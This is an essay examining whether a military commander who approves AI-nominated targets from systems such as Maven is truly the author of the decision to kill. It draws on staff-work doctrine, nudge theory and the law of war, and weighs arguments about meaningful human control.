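# Whether a Commander Who Chooses from Machine-Framed Targets Is the Author of the Decision to Kill

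## How a targeting system frames a commander's choice

A military decision-support system is software that informs or recommends decisions, while a human keeps the formal power to accept, revise or reject them. Armed forces use such software for supply, maintenance and war games, and increasingly for targeting, the work of choosing what or whom to attack and with which weapon. Targeting software sorts sensor data, proposes possible targets, ranks them and suggests how to strike them, and a commander then approves or refuses. Maven in the United States and Gospel and Lavender in Israel are the best-known examples. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that every command in the Marine Corps has had access to Maven since October 2026.

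A strike cannot happen without the commander's approval. But by the time she sees a list of targets, other people and their software have settled which targets it includes, their order and how they are described. Philosophers treat whether the decision to kill is then hers as a question about authorship. A person is the author of a decision when it expresses her own judgment of the reasons for and against it. She ratifies a decision when she formally approves what others have proposed without adding any judgment of her own.

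*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes decision-support systems from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves once someone has activated them, by how a mistake leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian as a fighter, it attacks the civilian. The same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a human believes the output and acts on it, so the human's response matters a great deal. The distinction can depend on how a system is set. The Patriot air-defence missile, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages without her.

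### Twelve nominations in ten minutes

In an invented example, drones and satellites over a contested town produce 400 detections in one night. Software and a small staff cut these to twelve nominations, which are possible targets that a system or an analyst puts forward for approval. The commander's screen lists the twelve in order of priority, each with the label "hostile", a confidence score, a recommended weapon and an estimate of how many civilians the strike would harm. The third is a truck behind a warehouse: hostile, 0.90, one guided bomb, two civilians. She may approve or reject any of the twelve, and she has ten minutes in total, an average of fifty seconds each.

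That pace is plausible. Probasco (2024) studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven, and reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that army leaders want firing units to be able to choose or dismiss a thousand targets in an hour. If a cell of twenty people, roughly the size of the one in those exercises, split that load evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

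### From detection to approval

Armies describe targeting as a cycle. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published doctrines into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. In the first phase, the commander or her superiors usually shape the search by stating the operation's purpose. Most of what happens to the truck before she sees it happens in the second phase. The order below is simplified, because the steps overlap and repeat in practice.

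The truck enters the process when a computer-vision model detects it in drone footage. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Maven then puts a yellow box around the object on the user's screen. Before any box appears, someone has chosen where the drone flies, which kinds of object the model is set to detect and how strong a match must be. Lowering that threshold flags more rocket launchers but also more farm trucks. Objects below the threshold get no box, and analysts who work from the boxes will probably never look at them.

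Blanchard and Bruun describe another way people can end up on a target list, in which a system flags an individual because data on his daily behaviour correlates with that of people already under suspicion. Someone had to decide which similarities would count.

**Filtering.** Next, the 400 possible targets are cut to twelve. Some of the 388 removed are duplicates or lie outside the area of operations. But Probasco describes this stage as filtering down to the lawful, valid targets, so a legal judgment, or a rule standing in for one, comes before the commander's own. When the commander later reviews the list, she can strike off a bad nomination, but she cannot easily notice that the 388 included a better target or one whose destruction would endanger nobody.

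A person or a machine must now classify the truck. Classification is hardest for objects that are military only because of how people are using them. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), on the ICRC's law and policy blog, gives the example of a system for spotting temporary command centres. If its training data poorly reflect local religious or cultural practice, the system may classify a peaceful gathering as enemy activity. Analysts are supposed to catch such errors, and CSIS notes that they remain responsible for validating the labels in Maven. But the commander receives a single word, "hostile", which combines an observation (a long load under a tarpaulin), an inference (the load is rockets) and something close to a verdict (the truck is a permissible target).

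NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI* describes Maven as attaching confidence scores to potential targets. Suppose all twelve nominations on a list score 0.90, and the scores are well calibrated, so that nine in ten labels with that score are correct. The expected number of wrong labels is 12 × 0.10 = 1.2. If the errors are independent, the chance that all twelve labels are right is 0.90 to the twelfth power, about 28 per cent, so a commander who approves each nomination because 0.90 seems high enough will more often than not approve at least one mistake.

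It is generous to assume that the scores are calibrated. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) warns that models tend to fail in settings unlike those they were trained on. For example, a model that learns to find flooded buildings from images of Houston would not necessarily work in Russia or Germany. Even an accurate score measures only how likely the label is to be correct, not whether the truck is worth bombing.

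**Ranking.** To put the truck third, the designers or the staff need a rule for comparing unlike things. A very simple one would be

R = V − wH

where R is the priority, V the military value on some scale, H the expected number of civilians harmed and w the weight that each civilian carries. Give the truck a value of 8 and two expected civilian casualties, and give a radar post elsewhere on the list a value of 6 and none. With w at 0.5 the truck scores 7 and outranks the radar post at 6. With w at 2 the truck falls to 4 and the radar post moves ahead. Real ranking methods are surely more complicated, but any method that takes both quantities into account needs some exchange rate between them. That is uncomfortably close to the judgment that the law of war asks of the commander under the name of proportionality, the rule that forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation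 to the expected military advantage.

Blanchard and Bruun observe that a system for prioritising targets influences which ones the user sees and focuses on. A commander with ten minutes to review twelve nominations may only glance at those at the bottom of the list.

**Weapon pairing.** CSIS reports that Maven includes an algorithm that proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets available for a strike, and that users can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) lists other factors such software can consider, including weapon effectiveness, reducing civilian damage and the rules of engagement. The civilian casualty estimate on the screen also depends on the pairing, so an estimate of two applies only to a particular weapon at a particular time. A smaller warhead, or waiting until the street is empty,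 might reduce it to zero, but the commander will see that alternative only if somebody has worked it out or she thinks to ask.

**The approval screen.** Finally, the request travels up the chain of command. Probasco notes that the interface can differ with the user's role and clearance, so someone has decided what the commander's version includes. Acting through the interface takes little effort. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*, a hostile commentary, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief saying "left click, right click, left click" as he moves a detection into the targeting workflow. The system's designers also decide whether refusing takes as few clicks as approving.

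### Choice architecture and nudges

Behavioural economists call arrangements like this one choice architecture, meaning the way someone selects, orders, labels and presents options to the person who must choose. A nudge is a feature of choice architecture that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing incentives. This definition of a nudge goes back to Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's book *Nudge* (2008). *The ethics of nudging* (Schmidt and Engelen, 2020) gives the standard example of a cafeteria that sells more apples by putting them at eye level.

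Placing the truck third instead of eleventh and filling in the guided bomb as the default weapon are both nudges in this sense. The civilian-harm estimate, taken as a bare figure, is not a nudge, because Schmidt and Engelen do not count merely providing information. Whether the filter is a nudge depends on whether the commander can call up the 388 other detections with a click. If she can, leaving them off the screen is a strong nudge. If she cannot, the filter has removed options, and the usual defence of nudges, that they preserve freedom of choice, does not apply.

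Schmidt and Engelen report that critics of nudging worry that nudged people are no longer the "authors" of their choices. The same worry applies to the commander, but a diner nudged toward an apple mostly affects himself, whereas the commander decides about other people's lives. Those people have a stake in whether anyone has actually weighed the reasons.

### Authorship, responsibility and liability

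Debates about military AI often confuse whether a commander's decision expresses her judgment with whether she deserves blame if it goes wrong and whether a court can punish her. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, offers a way to separate these questions. Attributability, his term for what makes someone the author of a decision, means that the decision reflects her own value judgments, as lenient sentences reflect a lenient judge. Accountability concerns blame, praise and legal sanction, and it normally requires that she knew what she was doing and had control over it. Answerability is the ability to explain and justify the decision to others.

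His example is a recruiter called Susan, who uses software to rank job applicants. She does not know how it weighs experience against other skills, or how it treats an applicant's commitment to diversity. If she follows its suggestions, value judgments that she never endorsed have shaped the outcome. The decision is then less hers, even if the software made no error and happens to match her values, because she needs some insight into what it treats as valuable. A commander who does not know that the ranking rule contains the weight w is in Susan's position. She might well have picked 0.5 herself, but the order of the list does not express her view of what a civilian life is worth against a rocket launcher.

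Limiting software to describing the situation and leaving recommendations to people may not avoid this. Nadibaidze and colleagues distinguish systems that describe, predict and prescribe, and they add that many do more than one of these. On the invented screen, the label describes, the casualty estimate predicts and the choice of weapon prescribes. Zeiser argues that even descriptive output can undermine attributability. The label "hostile" is a likely example, since it is worded as a description but has much the same effect as a recommendation.

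Either authorship or blame can be present without the other. Suppose the commander approves all twelve nominations in the first minute without opening a file, and the truck turns out to be carrying furniture. She contributed no judgment, so she is hardly the author in the full sense, yet she is plainly to blame for that omission. Suppose instead that she spends five of her ten minutes on the truck, asks for a second image, weighs two expected deaths against the rockets that hit the town yesterday, and approves. A family was sheltering in the warehouse, and nobody could have detected them. This decision is hers, but it is doubtful that she deserves blame for the family's deaths.

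The law of armed conflict holds commanders responsible for targeting decisions whatever technology they use, but it places no explicit limits on where in the process AI may appear, Lyngaas reported for CNN in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told him that investigators looking into a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output behind it. A lawyer could answer that question and identify the responsible officer from the chain of command without knowing whose judgment the strike expressed.

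### A question of degree

Zeiser holds that the loss of authorship comes in degrees, and small changes to the example support this. If the commander could set the weight herself that morning, open any of the 388 discarded detections and take an hour over the list, the software would be much like a competent staff. If the weight were hidden, the discarded detections were locked and one button approved all twelve nominations at once, it would be hard to say what she contributed beyond her rank. Nadibaidze and colleagues report concern that people in her position become mere "rubber stamps". A yes or no on each of twelve nominations already allows 4,096 different outcomes, so the number of options does not measure the danger. Her authorship can also vary within a single list, since she may judge the truck for herself and approve the radar post without scrutiny.

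The open question is how much framing, and of what kind, turns a formal choice into the ratification of a choice already made. Some hold that the commander remains the author because she has the authority, can refuse any nomination, and has always worked from options that a staff prepared. Opponents reply that she only ratifies, because the judgments that mattered went into the filter, the label and the ranking before she looked. Others hold that deferring to the system can be her own decision if she has grounds to think it more reliable than her reading of the evidence. Still others divide authorship among the commander, her analysts and the people who designed and configured the software, and think it is a mistake to look for a single author.

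## The view that the commander remains the author

People who hold this view regard choosing from a prepared list as ordinary command. They argue that a commander has never gathered her own intelligence or drawn up all her own options. She sets the purpose, others do the preparation, and she answers for the result. They see no reason why the decision should stop being hers if software now does some of the preparation.

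### The official American position

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2026 that "we follow the law and humans make decisions," and that AI was not making lethal decisions, Lyngaas reported. The United States had by then used AI heavily in its war with Iran, where, according to Lyngaas's sources, tools including Anthropic's Claude flagged potential targets for commanders. A Pentagon official told CNN that the people who operate an AI tool, and the officers above them, are responsible for using it lawfully. That could be true even if Hegseth's claim that humans make the decisions were false, because an officer can be responsible for a strike that she approved without thinking.

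Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the current version also requires anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The directive does not fix how much judgment is appropriate. American diplomats told a United Nations meeting in 2018 that "appropriate" is flexible on purpose, because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the setting.

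Allied governments use similar language. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, lists "appropriate human oversight" for Britain and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" for NATO. Campaigners go further and ask for meaningful human control, which requires humans to have real rather than nominal control over the use of force.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs weapons, so it does not plainly cover software like Maven. But under its definition, a weapon can identify potential targets, cue them to an operator and prioritize selected targets and still be semi-autonomous, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select targets for engagement. By that reasoning, everything the software did with the truck before it reached the commander's screen was assistance, and selection happened only when she approved, a conclusion her critics dispute.

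In April 2026 the Pentagon also revised its joint targeting doctrine, the manual on how American forces decide what to attack. It did not publish the new version, but Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and The Straits Times carried its account in *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. According to the doctrine, commanders "are responsible for the priorities, effects, and timing" in their area of operations, regardless of which automated tools they use. It also cautions against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

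A new chapter on the future of targeting is harder to reconcile with Hegseth's assurance. It describes current practice as one in which a human initiates actions, and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If a commander only monitors, the action goes ahead without her judgment unless she intervenes. The argument that she is the author rests on her approval, so it would not apply to such systems. When Bloomberg asked about the revision, a Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

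The policy on weapons may also change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle, and argues that the software linking detection to attack should count as a weapon system in its own right.

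The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September, but whether the Pentagon issued the update is unconfirmed. In December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the department's plans for drones and other unmanned systems without mentioning a new directive. That is only weak evidence that none had appeared, because the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it.

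The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, reads the memorandum as placing accountability for AI in the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. That reading would fit the view that the commander is the author, but the memorandum's accountability clause covers free speech, surveillance and privacy, and does not mention targeting. Some in Congress want a firmer guarantee, and O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, reported that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority.

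### The reasonable commander

The law of war judges a decision to attack by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. After NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, a committee advising the prosecutor of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered how to compare military advantage with harm to civilians. It thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh them differently, and proposed the judgment of a "reasonable military commander" as the standard.

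The tribunal's judges used a similar test in 2003, when they convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces had besieged Sarajevo. They asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

An older case shows how much allowance the law makes for a commander's limited knowledge. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic had his retreating troops devastate northern Norway because he expected Soviet forces to pursue them. In hindsight there was no military need for the destruction, but an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of that charge in 1948 (it convicted him of others) because the destruction could have seemed necessary from the situation as he saw it.

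Defenders of the commander's authorship find support in the law, under which a commander has always been expected to get her facts from other people and is judged on whether she used those facts reasonably. Lyngaas applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that the commander or her advisers must know where the intelligence came from, whether or not software curated it.

The standard gives less support on questions of value. The committee chose a commander as its measure because it wanted someone with a commander's experience to do the weighing, so it assumed that she does it. The standard can excuse her for not knowing that a family is sheltering in the warehouse, but it is much less clear that it excuses her for not knowing how little weight the ranking rule gives to the family's lives.

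### How a staff prepares a decision

The main argument for the view is a comparison with staff work. In 1943 Allied planners under the British general Frederick Morgan chose Normandy for the invasion of France, months before Dwight Eisenhower took command. Eisenhower and his ground commander, Bernard Montgomery, thought the plan too weak and enlarged the landing from three divisions to five. On 5 June 1944 Eisenhower ordered the invasion for the next day, relying on a weather forecast he could not check himself. In a note he drafted in case the invasion failed, he called the decision to attack his own and took any blame. Hardly anyone would say that Morgan or the forecasters made that decision.

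The US Army's planning manual, Field Manual 5-0, sets out a standard procedure for such work, called the military decision-making process. The process begins when a higher headquarters sends an order. The commander tells her staff how much time they have, and they work out which tasks the order involves, what limits it imposes and what they must assume.

She then gives the staff her guidance, which includes the purpose of the operation and what the situation should look like when it ends (her intent). She can also name options she wants them to explore or rule out. Around this time, she and her chief of staff settle the criteria for comparing plans, such as speed or the risk to civilians. If they waited until the plans were ready, someone could pick criteria to suit a plan he already liked.

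Next, the staff develops courses of action. A course of action is a complete option for carrying out the mission, and a staff with enough time usually prepares two or three. Each has to pass five screening tests:

- It must be feasible with the time and forces available.
- It must be acceptable, in that the expected gain justifies the cost and risk.
- It must be suitable, in that it accomplishes the mission within the commander's guidance.
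- It must be distinguishable from the other options.
- It must be complete, covering who does what, when, where and why.

The staff revises or drops options that fail. This screening resembles the filter that cut 400 detections to twelve nominations, since the commander may never hear about the discarded options. It also involves value judgments, because whether a gain justifies the losses is not a technical question.

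The staff then tests each course of action in a wargame. The officers describe a move, the intelligence officer answers as the enemy would, and the others respond. Someone records the likely losses and delays. Afterwards the staff compares the options, often by scoring them in a table, and presents them to the commander with a recommendation.

At this briefing she can approve one of the options, alter it, combine it with another or reject them all. If she proposes a new one, the staff wargames that too. Once she has approved a plan, the staff writes the orders.

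Commanders do not always have time for all this. When time is short, Army doctrine lets a commander tell her staff to develop a single option of her choosing. It also has a faster procedure for decisions during a battle, in which leaders look for one workable answer instead of comparing several. Quick decisions on limited information are therefore a familiar part of command, and a commander can make one and still be its author.

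### How the weights decide

A staff compares its options in a table called a decision matrix. Suppose the commander from the earlier example has to stop the rocket fire from the town. Her forces can strike the launch sites tonight (option A) or wait two days while residents leave (option B). The staff scores both options for speed and for civilian protection, from 1 to 3, with 3 the best. It then multiplies each score by the weight of its criterion and adds up the results for each option.

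| Option | Speed | Civilian protection | Total if speed counts double | Total if protection counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: strike tonight | 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| B: wait two days | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

With weights of 2 for speed and 1 for civilian protection, A gets 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 and B gets 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. Reversing the weights reverses the result. More generally, if s is the weight for speed and c the weight for civilian protection, then

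A − B = (3s + c) − (s + 3c) = 2(s − c)

so A wins whenever speed weighs more, and equal weights produce a tie. Nobody disputes the scores in this example, which leaves the choice between A and B to whoever sets the weights.

Someone who cannot change the weights can still affect the result. Suppose civilian protection counts double, and B leads by 7 to 5. If an officer gives A a 2 for civilian protection instead of a 1, the two options tie at 7. If the staff instead leaves that score at 1 and adds surprise as a third criterion with a weight of 1, scoring A at 3 and B at 1, the options tie at 8. Surprise mostly counts speed a second time here, although it sounds like a separate consideration.

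In the army's process, the chief of staff usually proposes the weights from the commander's guidance, and the commander can change them. She can see the weights in the briefing, object that protecting civilians should count double, and see the ranking of A and B reverse. Field Manual 5-0 also warns against relying on the matrix alone.

The list of twelve nominations also depends on the weight that the ranking rule gives to each civilian, but the screen shows only the resulting order. Defenders of the commander's authorship can fairly conclude that weights worked out by other people may still express her judgment, but only if those people started from her guidance or she has looked at the weights and accepted them.

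### When a staff steers its commander

Staffs do not always prepare options so honestly. In his memoir *White House Years* (1979), Henry Kissinger described officials who left a president with one real option and placed it in the middle. His joking example was a choice between nuclear war, present policy and surrender. In its 1997 manual on staff work, FM 101-5, the army tells staffs not to present one good course of action among several "throwaway" ones.

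In the autumn of 2009, for example, General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the American and NATO forces in Afghanistan, gave President Obama three main options for reinforcements: roughly 10,000 troops, mostly to train Afghan forces; 40,000; or about 85,000, which the United States could not realistically supply. The military leadership wanted 40,000. According to Bob Woodward's *Obama's Wars* (2010), Obama complained to his advisers that they had given him only one option. He eventually dictated his own terms, 30,000 troops and a withdrawal starting in July 2011.

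A decision-maker may also choose an option that was included only as padding. In January 2020 the *New York Times* reported that Pentagon officials had included the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani among the responses they offered President Trump. They did not expect him to choose it, but he did. According to the newspaper, officials had often offered presidents improbable options to make others look more palatable.

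Human staffs also produced bad target lists long before they had AI. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had nominated the building, believing it was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that his officers had used an unsound method to locate the agency. Reviewers missed the mistake because their databases still listed the embassy at its old address. One intelligence officer doubted it was the right building and telephoned to say so, but the strike went ahead.

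Defenders can point out that hidden filtering, slanted options and trusted labels all predate AI. But the comparison with staff work helps them only if commanders were the authors of their decisions when human staff framed the options. Whoever gave final approval to the Belgrade strike had little more insight into that nomination than a commander who trusts the word "hostile" on a screen. If the approval added no judgment to what the CIA had proposed, the strike is a pre-AI example of someone ratifying a decision without being its author.

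Obama is a better example for the defenders. His staff tried to steer him, but he noticed, objected and wrote his own option. The precedent therefore supports the view that commanders are authors when they use the powers the staff process gives them, but supports it much less when they merely have those powers.

### Which differences from a machine matter

If a commander with a good staff is the author of her decisions, a commander who chooses from a list of machine-nominated targets may be too. That depends on which features of the staff made the decisions hers.

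Guidance given beforehand seems the most important. The staff starts from what the commander wants, so the options they bring back respond to her request. Zeiser would count the decision as hers because it reflects her values. But no commander writes all the rules that her staff applies. Rules of engagement and lists of hospitals and other protected sites come from above, and nobody thinks that these take the decision away from her. She can likewise be the author of the decision without having set the detection threshold for trucks. Her guidance matters most where the preparation requires a value judgment within her authority, such as how much weight to give a civilian life.

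Questioning matters nearly as much, because it lets her find out what guidance alone did not settle. If she asks why the truck ranks third, a staff officer can tell her that it seemed about to move. If she knows that the road out of town is blocked, that reason fails and the ranking should change. Philosophers call a decision process reasons-responsive if it would yield a different decision given sufficient reason for one. Asking questions is one way for a commander to keep her own process reasons-responsive.

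Staff officers and the military lawyers who advise commanders can also dissent without being asked, which protects a commander from mistakes she would not have thought to look for. But a commander whose whole staff honestly agrees with her is still just as much the author of the decision, so dissent probably matters more for the quality of the decision than for whose decision it is.

The case for shared training is mixed. A commander and her operations officer have usually attended the same schools and used the same manuals, so she has a fair idea of how he will understand an order and what mistakes he tends to make. A computer-vision model may fail in ways that no officer would, for example by mistaking a load of long pipes for rockets because of the shadows. But people with the same training tend to have the same blind spots, and a model might detect something that the entire staff has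 learned to ignore.

The remaining difference is that an army can discipline a careless staff officer but not a ranking rule. This matters more for blame than for authorship. Dismissing the officer who padded the list of options would not make the commander's choice among them any more her own. But the prospect of discipline gives officers a reason to take care, which gives her a reason to rely on them.

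Testing and monitoring have to do that job for software, and the Pentagon's record on them is uneven. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office questioned ten officials, each helping to build a different military AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

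### Software that takes guidance

Defenders reply that developers can build software to take guidance and answer questions. The White House memorandum already calls for military AI to be steerable, which it defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue given objectives. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would field a network of AI agents to turn intelligence into options for commanders. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, promised that human judgment would stay at the centre of every targeting decision, NDTV reported.

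Such software might let the commander with twelve nominations set the weight of each expected civilian casualty at 2 instead of 0.5 before her shift. As in the earlier example, this would move the radar post ahead of the truck, and the order of the list would then reflect her own values. She could also ask whether any way of striking the truck would reduce the estimated civilian casualties from two to zero. The software might compare other weapons and times and find that a smaller warhead after curfew would do so. This exchange is similar to a staff briefing.

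Developers could also build in checks that work somewhat like dissent. According to The Straits Times, several targeting experts hope for automated checks that compare proposed targets with public sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a human to review. A check against an up-to-date map of Belgrade might have prevented the strike on the embassy.

This reply refutes the claim that no machine could do the work of a staff. It does not show that current systems do that work, and even a better system would have some of the same difficulties. A number captures only part of what an operations officer would understand from an instruction such as "keep the market working". Language models can interpret such instructions, but the commander cannot assume they will do so as her officers would. When she asks about a ranking, the answers must also match how the software produced it.

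Even at a high rate of strikes, commanders can have time to ask many questions about each target if enough people share the work. Lyngaas reported that Michael Kurilla, the retired general who oversaw the American bombing of Iran in 2025, said his command had built a system able to strike over a thousand targets every 24 hours. If one person approved a thousand targets in a day without a break, each would get 86 seconds. With twenty people on duty around the clock, each target would get almost half an hour.

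The commander in the example has ten minutes for twelve nominations. She can set the weight before the list appears, so that part of the remedy takes none of the ten minutes. But every question she asks about the truck leaves less time for the other eleven nominations.

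## The view that the commander only ratifies

Critics of machine-framed targeting think the commander's questions about the truck come too late, because most of the judgments behind the decision to kill went into the list before she saw it.

### Options the commander never sees

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) describes a strike in which the aircraft have only minutes of fuel left when the software highlights a single building. The commander can refuse, but her screen shows no alternatives. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, uses "triage trap" for a workflow in which software determines which options reach the commander before she weighs any of them.

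The triage trap differs from automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice more than its accuracy or the available evidence warrants. A commander with automation bias sees both the truck and the radar post and picks the truck because it ranks higher, though the case for the radar post is better. In the triage trap, she never sees the better option. Suppose the filter discarded a fuel depot outside the town, and destroying it would have stopped the rocket fire without endangering anyone. However sceptical she was about the truck, she might still not think of the depot. Training people to question software may reduce automation bias, but Talbert argues that addressing the triage trap requires rules about what the software must show.

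He contrasts the trap with a failure of the Patriot air-defence system during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The crews had human observations that contradicted the automated threat classifications, but they gave those observations too little weight and trusted the classifications, which contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft.

His own example of a disappearing option comes from a training exercise. Software was monitoring a hotel's cameras for a member of the opposing team, who left by a side exit in a simple disguise. The software demoted that camera's footage below more confident matches from elsewhere. When another sensor suggested that the person had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised an uneven gait.

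Talbert offers this as an illustration, not as proof. It also suggests that someone can rediscover an option if they still have access to the raw footage and a reason to look at it, though the commander with twelve nominations may have neither.

### Too little time to judge

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) focus more on time in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*. Campaigners first demanded meaningful human control over autonomous weapons. The paper extends that demand to decision-support systems, because a person who approves every strike may still lack the time to deliberate about any of them.

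Scarcity of time can be inherent or induced. It is inherent when the situation sets the deadline. For example, a nuclear missile typically reaches its target in under thirty minutes, and leaders must decide how to respond before then. Scarcity is induced when superiors press people to keep up with the software, as Israeli personnel reportedly experienced in Gaza.

Some hope that AI will give nuclear decision-makers more time by detecting launches faster. Amoroso and colleagues reply that leaders would also have to verify the alert, since even a very accurate system can raise a false alarm. If T is the time from launch to impact, d the time needed to detect the launch and v the time needed to verify it, then

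time left to deliberate = T − d − v

Suppose T is 25 minutes. If human analysts take 6 minutes to detect and verify a launch, 19 minutes remain. If software detects it in 1 minute but people need 7 more to check the result, only 17 remain.

Either the enemy or her own army may have imposed the commander's ten-minute limit. If the truck is about to fire, she has to decide quickly, as commanders often have. If the truck has been under a tarpaulin since yesterday, the army could give her an hour or a second officer. By giving her only ten minutes, it has denied her the time to judge, which makes it much harder for the army to present the result as her judgment.

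Time pressure makes framing more powerful, because people in a hurry tend to rely on what is in front of them and neglect what is missing. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this habit "what you see is all there is". Amoroso and colleagues add that officers have an incentive to go along with the software, because they can blame the system if they accept a bad recommendation but take the blame personally if they wrongly override it.

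Their condition for extended meaningful human control, applied to the truck, requires that the commander be able to check whether it really is a rocket launcher, form an informed judgment about the recommendation to bomb it, foresee the likely effects, and filter the system's information and advice. She could do all this for each of the twelve nominations and still not know about the fuel depot, so meeting the condition would not be enough to get her out of the triage trap.

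### Who controls the choice architecture

Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins*, an essay on AI in warfare, distinguishes agency, or control over one's actions, from cognitive autonomy. A person with cognitive autonomy understands the context, the influences on her and her own goals well enough to tell when to keep a choice and when to change it. The commander has agency, since nobody strikes the truck unless she approves. But the essay concludes that the decision is not her own if the reasoning behind her approval is not her own. It also equates losing control over choice architecture, the way options are presented, with losing control over reasoning.

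The view that the commander only ratifies goes too far. Eisenhower did not control how his planners and forecasters presented the invasion of Normandy to him, but he still reasoned about it. It is easier to defend the essay's more modest claim that human oversight is plausible when people have independent information and may be illusory when they rely on the same inputs as the machine. The commander can test the label "hostile" against a scout's report on the warehouse, but she has much less to test it with if she has only the drone image that the software used.

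Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, a two-part series for the US National Defense University, argue that the problem begins at a low level of automation. They distinguish five levels, from software that gathers data and makes recommendations to systems that adapt and act by themselves. The commander with twelve nominations is roughly at level two, where software prioritises options. She keeps primary authority, but the framing begins to shape her perception before she deliberates. They say that early deployments in intelligence and surveillance have demonstrated this effect, though they do not name any. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor* describes a similar process as "cognitive compression", in which the human remains in charge only in name.

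### Synthesized Command and Control

As a remedy, Annett and Giordano propose building the commander's intent into the software in advance, as constraints and weights that apply throughout an operation. They call this model Synthesized Command and Control and set it out most fully in *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2026). They reject the usual assurance that no machine can use lethal force without human approval, because algorithms may already have positioned forces and prioritised targets by the time a human approves. But having a human approve every earlier step would lose the speed that makes the software attractive.

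They explain the model by analogy with filtering a signal. A(f) is the system's activity at frequency f. Low frequencies stand for things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent, and high frequencies for quick reactions to local events. A weighting function W(f) strengthens or weakens each component to produce the system's actual behaviour, S(f). Written as an ordinary filter, this is

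S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

Suppose the truck starts its engine and the software would normally raise the truck's priority by 4 points. If W is 0.25 for such rapid changes and 1 for slow components, the priority rises by only 1 point, while a standing instruction to protect the market keeps its full effect. The model is still a sketch. The caption to the paper's diagram defines S differently, as supervisory constraints, and the paper does not explain how an officer would derive W from an order.

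Under the proposal, the commander becomes an author earlier in the process, because final approval is not enough. This could work for standing value judgments, such as how much weight to give each expected civilian casualty, if she makes them herself. But she cannot make every judgment in advance. In a 2013 report to the United Nations, the human rights lawyer Christof Heyns noted that a target's value constantly changes, so an attacker must assess proportionality case by case. Annett and Giordano's first outline of the model, in *Losing the Loop*, allowed for this better because it required human checkpoints at set thresholds of escalation.

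### The argument step by step

These writers propose different remedies but make mostly the same argument about the curated set, which is the nominations left after filtering, as ranked and labelled for the commander.

1. *A decision to kill is the commander's own only if it expresses her own judgment of the main reasons for and against it.* People who divide authorship among the commander, her analysts and the software's designers dispute this, since they think a decision can be partly hers even when others supplied much of the judgment.
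2. *Other people and their software settle most of those reasons before she sees the curated set.* The dispute here is whether framing can ever be neutral. If every presentation settles something, the same is true of the options that human staffs prepare, and the argument may prove too much.
3. *She has not made those earlier judgments her own.* Defenders of ordinary command reply that she has if the judgments follow from her guidance. Defenders of deference reply that she has if she has grounds to think the system more reliable than herself. Disclosing the ranking logic might also let her adopt it as her own.
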